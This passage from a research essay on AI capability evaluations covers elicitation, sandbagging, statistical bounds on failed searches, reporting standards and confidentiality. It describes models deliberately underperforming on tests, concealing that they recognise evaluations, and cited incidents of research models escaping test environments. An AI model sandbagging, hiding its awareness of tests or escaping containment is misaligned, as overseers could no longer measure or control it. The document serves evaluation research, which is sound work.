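The second argument relies on fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself. It holds only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, the training signal penalizes that underperformance, and the penalty removes it.

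Each requirement can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If secret collusion with other models is one of the test tasks, the model could sandbag on that task alone, and the training would not correct it. A model might also detect that it did not write the demonstrations, imitate them during training and underperform when it generates its own text. Redwood Research suggests splicing human completions into the model's writing at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict which kind of text comes next.

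The training signal is weak if human graders can't tell a good answer from a mediocre one, or if the demonstrations are worse than the model's own approach. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants did. Training an agent to work as people do could therefore lower its score. And if the model sandbags only rarely, training may not remove the sandbagging, because removing it barely changes the training loss.

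Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write demonstrations of a skill no human has. The second argument is therefore much stronger for known types of security flaw than for types that only the model could discover. Redwood Research does not claim either argument always succeeds, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

### How much repeated failure rules out

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds under a particular configuration. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, if the attempts are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

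$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the *Blow Out* question, the $n=128$ failures put an upper bound of 2.3% on the original harness's success rate but no bound on the revised harness's.

The attempts have to be independent examples of whatever the claim is about. Suppose the 128 failures come from four attempts at each of 32 tasks, and the claim is about other tasks of the same kind. If attempts at the same task nearly always have the same outcome, the evaluator has only about 32 independent observations, and the bound rises to 9%.

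A low success rate per attempt may not protect against an attacker who can keep trying. At 2.3% per attempt, an attacker who makes 30 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with $K$ attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, an evaluator needs about $58K$ failed attempts and no successes. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that means roughly 58,000 failed attempts.

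Testing more configurations also loosens the bound. If an evaluator runs 72 configurations 128 times each and never sees a success, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3% for any one configuration chosen in advance, but about 5.5% if it must hold for all 72 at once.

### Estimating what a search has not yet produced

Failed runs can also show whether a search is still turning up anything new. Software testers face a similar problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared this to ecologists counting species in a rainforest. If many of the species in a sample have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number:

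$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials, $f_1$ is the number of kinds of outcome that have occurred exactly once, and $\hat U$ is the estimated chance that the next trial produces a new kind.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without causing a crash, and 447 of the paths it had found through the code had come up only once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had come up once, which lowered the estimate to about 0.8 in a million. A crash would have been a new kind of outcome, so the estimate also serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing*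 (2018) describes the same use.

An evaluator could sort 500 failed runs of one harness by the approach the model took. If ten approaches occurred exactly once, the next run has about a 2% chance of trying something new. This is a weaker limit on the chance of success than the $3/n$ bound, which is 0.6% for 500 failures. The estimate is more useful for deciding what to do next. If every run followed one of three familiar approaches, another 500 runs will probably do the same, and the evaluator should change the harness. The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the runs, since treating every small variation as a separate approach increases the number that occur only once.

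The estimate assumes that every trial comes from the same source, and an adaptive search breaks this assumption. AFL builds new inputs out of earlier ones that reached new code, so one discovery can make a whole region of the program reachable. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. A related formula predicted 71.7% coverage after 15 minutes, but actual coverage was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the gap to AFL's adaptive sampling.

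Most of Böhme's later predictions were accurate to within a percentage point, and in tests on six programs the errors shrank as the number of inputs grew. A guided search over harnesses may try only 40 candidates, too few to reach that stage, and each is based on earlier ones, so a sudden jump remains possible throughout. The estimate is safer for repeated runs of one fixed harness, or for harnesses that a program generates at random without learning from the results. Even then, it covers only what the generator could produce, just as Böhme's figures covered only the inputs that AFL could build from its starting files.

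### Updating on a null result

An evaluator who knows the detection rate can calculate how far a failed search should lower the probability that the model has the capability. If $\pi$ is the probability before the search and $d$ is the detection rate, the probability after a null result is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

After a failed search, the probability that the model has the capability is the chance that it has the capability and the search misses it, divided by the total chance that the search fails. That total is the first chance plus the chance that the model lacks the capability, assuming that a model without the capability never produces a valid success. With a prior of 30% and a detection rate of 80%, the probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%.

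| Prior probability | Detection rate 40% | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 47% | 23% | 7% |

At a detection rate of 40%, a null result lowers a 30% prior only to about 20%, which is unlikely to change a decision about release. Lowering it to 1% takes a detection rate of nearly 98%, which few evaluators could demonstrate. Even finding all of ten planted capabilities supports a detection rate of only about 74%, which would leave a probability of 10%.

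A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches with detection rates of 40% reduce the 30% prior to about 13%. If the second search can only find what the first could, the probability stays at the 20% reached after the first search, regardless of how much effort went into the second.

The prior is a judgement, based on evidence such as the model's results on related tasks and the abilities of similar models. If the search has a detection rate of 80%, two people who start at 10% and 60% will still disagree after the same null result, at 2% and 23%. Part of their disagreement may be about deliberate underperformance, which the search probably detects less often than ordinary under-elicitation.

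Suppose the 30% prior consists of a 25% chance that the model has the capability and cooperates, and a 5% chance that it has the capability and hides it. If the search detects 80% of the cooperative cases and none of the hidden ones, the probability after a null result is 12.5%, not 8%. Half of that 12.5% is the chance that the model is hiding the capability. Running more harnesses would barely reduce that chance, so the evaluator should turn to fine-tuning or to tests that change the model's incentives.

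### Rising curves and margins for later methods

A null result holds for the budget the evaluator allowed. McFadyen and colleagues found many performance curves still rising at the largest budget they tried, and an all-or-nothing score can hide such a rise completely. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model completes 6 of them with 10 million tokens, 9 with 20 million and 12 with 40 million. Its success rate on the full attack is zero at all three budgets, yet it gains three steps with each doubling. If that continued, the model would complete the attack with about 250 million tokens.

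The trend may not continue, because the last steps could be the hardest. Böhme mentions that ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the size of the sample. By that standard, the evaluator can reasonably predict that 80 million tokens won't be enough either, since the trend gives 15 steps at that budget, but shouldn't conclude that the model can't complete the attack. A flat curve supports a broader claim, but only about that harness.

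New methods can raise a model's score even at a fixed budget. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. It stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public harness known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Both figures are now out of date, but an evaluator who had seen only the 33% result would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not solve half of the tasks.

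To allow for such gains, an evaluator can set a safety margin using older models that others later tested with better methods on similar tasks. The margin should match one of the larger gains, because the median gain would be too small for about half of the models. Suppose a score of 50% would be dangerous, and large gains over six months have been about 25 points. The evaluator should then treat any score above 25% as too close to the dangerous level. A model that scores 15% passes for six months and then needs another test, while one that scores 30% does not pass.

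Past gains can understate future ones if few people tried to improve the score. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 with little elicitation and with strong elicitation. The two forecasts differed by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. They think the Cybench gap was smaller mainly because people had put far less work into harnesses for it. A small past gain is therefore a poor reason to leave only a small margin for better elicitation.

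Gains also differ between models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent, while another model scored highest in OpenCode. OpenCode does not continue a response that hits the length limit. Of the 34 Qwen runs that ended this way, 33 failed. An evaluator who estimated the margin from a model that rarely writes long responses would have missed this effect.

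The size of the margin should also depend on who controls the weights. If the model stays on the developer's servers, Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation as harnesses and training methods improve, so the margin only has to last until the next test. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot take the model back, so the margin has to cover every method that anyone might invent while people still use the model. Past gains are not a reliable guide to how large that margin should be.

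### Whether any test can show inability

Barnett and Thiergart think that no evaluation, however thorough, can set an upper bound on a model's capabilities if it only observes behaviour. They argue that even failing every component of a dangerous task is not reassuring, because a model that barely fails each one might learn enough from its context to pass.

Goemans et al. and Redwood Research defend narrower claims that cover only certain attackers, resources and periods of time. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They write that for misuse of an existing model, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, so an evaluation could work in principle if the evaluators were better at elicitation than the attackers. They thought in 2024 that current evaluations fell short of that standard, which is a criticism of how people run them rather than of the method. On misuse, the two sides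 mostly disagree about how good evaluators are or could become.

The disagreement is harder to settle when a model acts on its own against its developers' wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human knows how to elicit, so showing that the red team was better than the attackers is not enough. Redwood Research thinks fine-tuning can often remove deliberate underperformance, but acknowledges that both elicitation and the tests of elicitation may miss some abilities. For this kind of risk, failing to find an ability with prompts and harnesses is weak evidence that the model lacks it, and Barnett and Thiergart are right to want more than behavioural tests.

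*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out mathematically what a limited number of tests can establish. It defines a capability as a summary of how a fixed model performs over a whole family of tasks. The evaluator knows the family but can query the model only a limited number of times and cannot look inside it.

Their positive results are about averages. Suppose there are $m$ groups of users, each with its own mix of tasks, and the evaluator wants to estimate every group's average score to within $\varepsilon$. If the groups are unrelated, the number of queries needed is at least proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$, which is hardly better than testing each group separately. Finding only the most extreme group's score is no easier. The same reasoning suggests that an evaluator can't find the best of $m$ unrelated prompts without testing each one.

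If the groups' tasks overlap, one set of queries can serve them all. The evaluator draws tasks from a common mix $q$ and gives each result more weight for the groups that meet that task more often. To be right about every group with probability $1-\delta$, this needs on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad V=\min_q\max_i\sum_z\frac{(p_i(z)-q(z))^2}{q(z)}$$

queries, where $p_i(z)$ is how often group $i$ meets task $z$. $V$ measures how far the groups are from the best common mix.

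For example, suppose one group's tasks are 80% web attacks and 20% network attacks, while another group's are the reverse. If the test set is half web attacks and half network attacks, $V$ is 0.36, so the overlap is large and the test needs few tasks. If the model succeeds on 10% of the web attacks and 30% of the network attacks, its average success rate is 14% for the first group and 26% for the second. Wu and colleagues also show that the number of tasks needed must grow in proportion to $V/\varepsilon^2$, provided that no group concentrates too heavily on tasks the evaluator almost never draws.

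Their negative result concerns claims without exceptions, such as "the model gets every addition right". They consider small logic circuits that take $n$ bits of input, and count the inputs on which a circuit fails. An evaluator with $T$ queries cannot reliably estimate this count to within $M$ if

$$T\,(2M+1)\le 2^{\,n-2}$$

To prove this, Wu and colleagues compare a circuit that never fails with one that fails only on a randomly placed block of $2M+1$ neighbouring inputs. The queries usually miss the block, and when they do, the two circuits give identical answers. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks but have not proved it.

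The same argument applies with success and failure swapped. Inputs of 40 bits have about 1.1 trillion possible values. If a model succeeds on only one of them, an evaluator who tries 275 billion has a 25% chance of finding it. A realistic amount of testing therefore can't show that no prompt works, unless the evaluator knows something more about the model.

This does not conflict with the $3/n$ bound, which limits the share of prompts that work, provided the evaluator samples prompts at random. That bound can be enough to support a claim about misuse if attackers are no better than the evaluator at finding the rare prompt that works, but not if someone already knows the prompt, as the people who set the password on a locked model do.

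An evaluator who knows something about a model's structure can test even a claim that allows no exceptions. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, and it computes the wrong one, 20 random tests will miss the error less than one time in a million. Wu and colleagues leave open which properties of more realistic models would allow similar guarantees.

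## Reporting the limits of a search

Readers can judge a failed search or a modest score only if they know what the evaluator tried. A score of 35% might come from one untuned prompt or from the best of a thousand harnesses, and people deciding whether to release a model should treat these cases differently.

In this invented example, with invented figures, a company plans to add safeguards to a model if the model can break into at least half of a class of small web applications. It hires an evaluator, who has 40 practice applications: 3 for trying things by hand, 17 for tuning and 20 held out for the final score. The evaluator runs 24 listed configurations on the tuning applications, then gives the best one to an optimiser, which writes 30 more candidates. With the candidate that has the best tuning score, the model breaks into 7 of the 20 held-out applications, or 35%.

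### What the report has to contain

| Item | Why readers need it | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It determines which set-ups count | What a skilled individual with $50 per target could get from the model |
| Space allowed | It separates set-ups that failed from set-ups the rules excluded | Any harness built from public tools; no hints about the flaw; no fine-tuning |
| Configurations tried and discarded | The best of many scores contains luck, and the list shows where nobody looked | 24 listed and 30 from the optimiser, with every tuning score |
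| Who or what chose them | People and programs tend to repeat their own ideas | Two engineers wrote the list; an AI coding agent revised its best entry |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at a welcome score biases the result | 30 candidates, a number fixed in advance; the 28th was the best |
| Budget | More tokens or attempts might change the score | One run per task, with up to 10 million tokens ($40) |
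| Feedback | Real users may not have it | The model sees whether a break-in worked, as an attacker would |
| Held-out result | It removes the luck of choosing a winner | 7 of 20 |
| Detection rate | It determines how much a failure to find something better is worth | Not measured |
| Known gaps | They show what a further test should try | One optimiser run; no fine-tuning; no test for deliberate underperformance |

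Leaving out discarded results can make a reported score too low as well as too high. Suppose a developer wants a low score and has four finished harnesses, each with a true success rate of 50%. If it tests each on a separate set of 20 tasks and publishes only the lowest result, it has a 43% chance of reporting 35% or less. To prevent this, the International Network wants evaluators to record each change they made, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also considers it best practice to agree on the experiments before testing starts.

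A model's name isn't enough to identify the system tested. The Network warns that a model's capabilities can change materially depending on the context length a provider allows and how precisely it stores the weights. It advises evaluators to record the provider, the model version and the exact version of the evaluation code, and to keep full logs that distinguish trial runs from final ones.

OpenAI wants reports to state how many results were affected by refusals. If 4 of the 13 failures in the invented evaluation were refusals, the model might have solved up to 11 of the 20 tasks without them. That would be 55%, which is above the company's threshold.

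Readers also need to know who had influence over the report. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes disclosing six kinds of context, including the auditor's identity, the resources they could access and who reviewed the work. In the invented case, the company pays the evaluator and would benefit from a low score, so the report should state whether the company could edit it or block publication.

### Four forms of result

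The evaluator can present the same runs as a single score, a range, a curve or a cost.

| Form | Invented result | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 35% on held-out tasks (95% interval 18% to 57%) | How well does this harness work on similar tasks? |
| Range over configurations | 0% to 41% for the listed configurations and 53% for the optimiser's best, all on tuning tasks | How much does the set-up matter? |
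| Curve over budgets | 20% at 2.5 million tokens, 25% at 5 million, 35% at 10 million | Would a larger budget help? |
| Cost per success | $89 | Could an attacker afford it? |

A single score can describe either the tasks tested or the wider class they stand for. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that NIST, the American standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar ones. In the invented case, the score of 7 out of 20 is exact for the 20 applications tested, while the interval of 18% to 57% is for other applications of the same kind. NIST recommends estimating such uncertainty with generalised linear mixed models, the family that includes the regression in CAFE. It tested this method on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that it was often more precise than current techniques.

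The range shows how much a user would lose by choosing a poor set-up, but some of it is noise, because each of the 17 tasks is worth 6 points. The optimiser's best candidate fell from 53% on the tuning tasks to 35% on the held-out ones. Part of this drop is probably because the winning candidate was lucky on the tuning tasks, and the harness may also have become too specialised for them.

An evaluator can get the curve without extra runs by checking which tasks the model had solved by each token count. This works only if the model isn't told its limit, because a model told it has 5 million tokens may spend them differently. In the invented case, two of the seven successes came after 5 million tokens, so a cap of 5 million would have missed them.

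OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the end of that range. In such cases, OpenAI advises describing the score as performance under that harness and budget, and stating clearly that it is only a lower-bound estimate of capability. Reports that leave out the curve of performance against budget may conceal that the budget was too small, which is a common problem. One criticism in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, is that evaluators use a fraction of the computing power that models get in real deployment.

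To calculate cost per success, the evaluator divides the cost of all the runs, including failures, by the number of successes $x$:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{x}$$

The 13 failed runs each used the full $40, for a total of $520. The seven successful runs finished early and cost $100 altogether. The full $620 comes to about $89 per success, while the successful runs alone averaged about $14. OpenAI points out that even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

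The $89 figure is a useful guide for an attacker willing to break into any of the 20 applications. It is much less useful to someone with one particular target, because the model may have no chance on some of the 13 applications it failed. The figure also leaves out the cost of finding the harness. Running 54 configurations on 17 tasks takes 918 runs, which could cost up to $36,720. An attacker who obtains the finished harness avoids that expense.

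### Three conclusions from the same evaluation

An overclaiming report might conclude:

> The model can break into 35% of small web applications. This is well below the 50% threshold, so the company does not need extra safeguards.

This conclusion treats one harness's score as the most the model can do. The statistical uncertainty alone rules out the conclusion, because the interval reaches 57%. A narrower interval would not justify it either, since testing more applications in the same harness would not show what the model could do with a better harness or a larger budget. The conclusion also omits the 10-million-token limit, so a reader cannot tell that the score was still rising. Reporting the tuning score of 53% would err in the other direction, by claiming more capability than the evidence supports.

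A correct conclusion is longer:

> With up to 10 million tokens per run, the model broke into 7 of 20 held-out applications (35%; 95% interval 18% to 57%). It used the harness that performed best of 54 on other tasks. Two successes came after 5 million tokens, and the best harness appeared near the end of the search, so a larger budget or a longer search would probably raise the score. The results do not show that the model stays below 50%.

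The company can add the safeguards now, or it can pay for runs with 20 million tokens and a second search from a different starting harness. If neither brings an improvement, it will have better evidence, though not proof, that the model is below the threshold.

Some reports would be too cautious to help:

> Other prompts, tools or budgets might give a different score, so the evaluation supports no conclusion about the model's capabilities.

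The first sentence is true of every evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research similarly said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results generalise much beyond the settings tested. But the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The model broke into seven applications that neither the engineers nor the optimiser had used in the search. If those runs were valid, the model can do this kind of work, and someone with the same harness could probably repeat the result for at most $40 per attempt, which a company would not learn from the cautious version alone.

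### What the existing guidance covers

NIST introduced its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The International Network still linked to the draft in its own guidance that July.

The guidelines from NIST, the Network and OpenAI are voluntary, as is STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for presenting evaluation results in developers' model reports. UK AISI publishes its elicitation protocol as advice, and it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers.

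The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance.

| Guidance | Requests relevant to elicitation | Main limitation for reporting a search |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Match the protocol to the objective; document settings; qualify the claims | Covers only automated benchmarks |
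| International Network | Record discarded settings and reasons; keep tuning and final tasks separate; report uncertainty | Leaves interpretation and most agent questions to other guides; no stopping rule or detection rate |
| UK AISI's protocol | Run elicitation as an experiment, with separate sets of tasks | A method for running experiments, not a template for reports |
| OpenAI's list | State the claim, tested system, budget, elicitation methods, validity checks and, where applicable, cost per success | No record of discarded configurations, stopping rule or detection rate |
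| EU code, Appendix 3 | Show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility; match the elicitation skills of relevant attackers | Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, not to the public |
| STREAM | Describe the model version, the safeguards during testing and the elicitation methods | Began with chemical and biological benchmarks |

The Network's guidance and OpenAI's list work best together. An evaluator could follow OpenAI's list by describing only the best-performing harness in detail, without disclosing that 53 others did worse. The Network asks for the discarded settings but leaves out much of what matters for agents, such as the design of the harness. Neither requires evaluators to estimate how often the search misses a capability.

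In the EU code, a result has internal validity if it reflects what the evaluator meant to measure rather than a fault in the test, and external validity if it holds outside the test conditions. After a guided search, an evaluator can make the final score reproducible by saving the finished harness, but readers need the search logs to see how the evaluator arrived at it.

A protocol designed for fair comparison can work against strong elicitation. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example from NIST's draft, a cap of 500,000 weighted tokens on an agent's input and output. The cap stops one system from beating another just by using more computing. But in UK AISI's tests, many performance curves were still rising at 10 million tokens or more, so a low score under the smaller cap would be weak evidence that a model can't do a long task. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on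 Draft Best Practices*, NIST also wants evaluators to state their uncertainty and qualify their claims. Those qualifications should mention a tight token budget.

NIST has since begun work on studies of how much AI helps people. It released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February. Such studies could help with claims about particular groups of users, which automated benchmarks address only indirectly.

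### What some published reports disclose

In 2026 the American government's evaluation centre, CAISI, published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The assessment lists CAISI's own tests separately from the results Z.ai reported. The distinction matters because Z.ai may have used different harnesses and had a reason to publish its best scores. An appendix of about two pages covers the evaluation set-up.

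CAISI said it aimed to assess GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare the model with earlier American and Chinese ones. A comparison needs a shared set-up, which may not bring out GLM-5.2's best performance, so readers should check the set-up appendix before treating a comparison score as a limit on the model's capability.

Epoch AI's report on the Erdős problems discloses more about cost than most benchmark scores do. It separates the benchmark result from the later attempts and includes the failures, so readers can calculate that Epoch spent roughly $70,000 for each additional problem solved, although no successful run on those problems cost more than $1,384. A reader who saw only the successful runs would greatly underestimate the cost of getting such a result.

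Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results on whether the model notices it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% and 2.3% rates may come from different conditions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often the model concealed its awareness. Still, they are a good reason not to treat the absence of expressed awareness in transcripts as evidence that a model didn't recognize a test. The International Network gives the same warning and asks evaluators to report any awareness the model expresses.

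To rely on a low capability score, a reader needs this kind of information, even though it makes the score harder to interpret. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol is similarly useful because it gives an estimate for each way of treating cheating, not just for METR's standard method.

### Cost, confidentiality and misuse

Most of the checklist costs little, because evaluation software can record configurations, budgets and scores automatically. The detection rate is the expensive exception, since measuring it in the invented case could cost another $36,720 to repeat the whole search on tasks with a known solution. Running more held-out tasks is much cheaper. The final test cost $31 per task, so going from 20 tasks to 80 would add about $1,860 and halve the margin of error, although somebody would have to write the new tasks.

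The Network does not say which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. A sensible order is to publish everything already on record, then pay for more held-out tasks, and measure the detection rate only if a decision depends on a failed search. An evaluator without the resources to measure it can still write "not measured" so that readers don't assume the search was thorough.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers have privacy and security concerns about giving outsiders access to their systems, and that evaluators need to keep held-out tasks secret, since a developer who saw them could train on them. Publishing every task and transcript would therefore damage later evaluations.

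But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a developer's account. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses incidents in which research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting the incidents, but notes that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened. OpenAI makes its own reporting list subject to security and confidentiality concerns, which leaves a developer a lot of room to decide what to withhold.

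Evaluators can keep the tasks private and still publish the number of tasks and configurations, the budget, the stopping rule and the spread of scores. They should also state what they withheld and who asked them to withhold it. An independent auditor could then check the public summary against the full logs. Six large AI companies pledged in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary. NPR reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and have less power than the companies they assess. If a developer can dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding, the audit is a weak substitute for publication.

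The risk of misuse is greatest for the finished harness. In the invented case, publishing its code would spare an attacker the search, and publishing a working jailbreak would be just as harmful, so the evaluator should withhold both. This objection is much weaker for the rest of the checklist, because an attacker gains little from learning that the evaluator tried 54 configurations or stopped at 10 million tokens. Attackers might learn from the curve that a larger budget is worthwhile, but they could discover that by letting a run continue.

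Readers cannot check a withheld harness for hints about the flaws or stored solutions to particular tasks. A reviewer with access to the code can do this for them and try a much weaker model in the same harness. The report should give the results even if the code stays secret.
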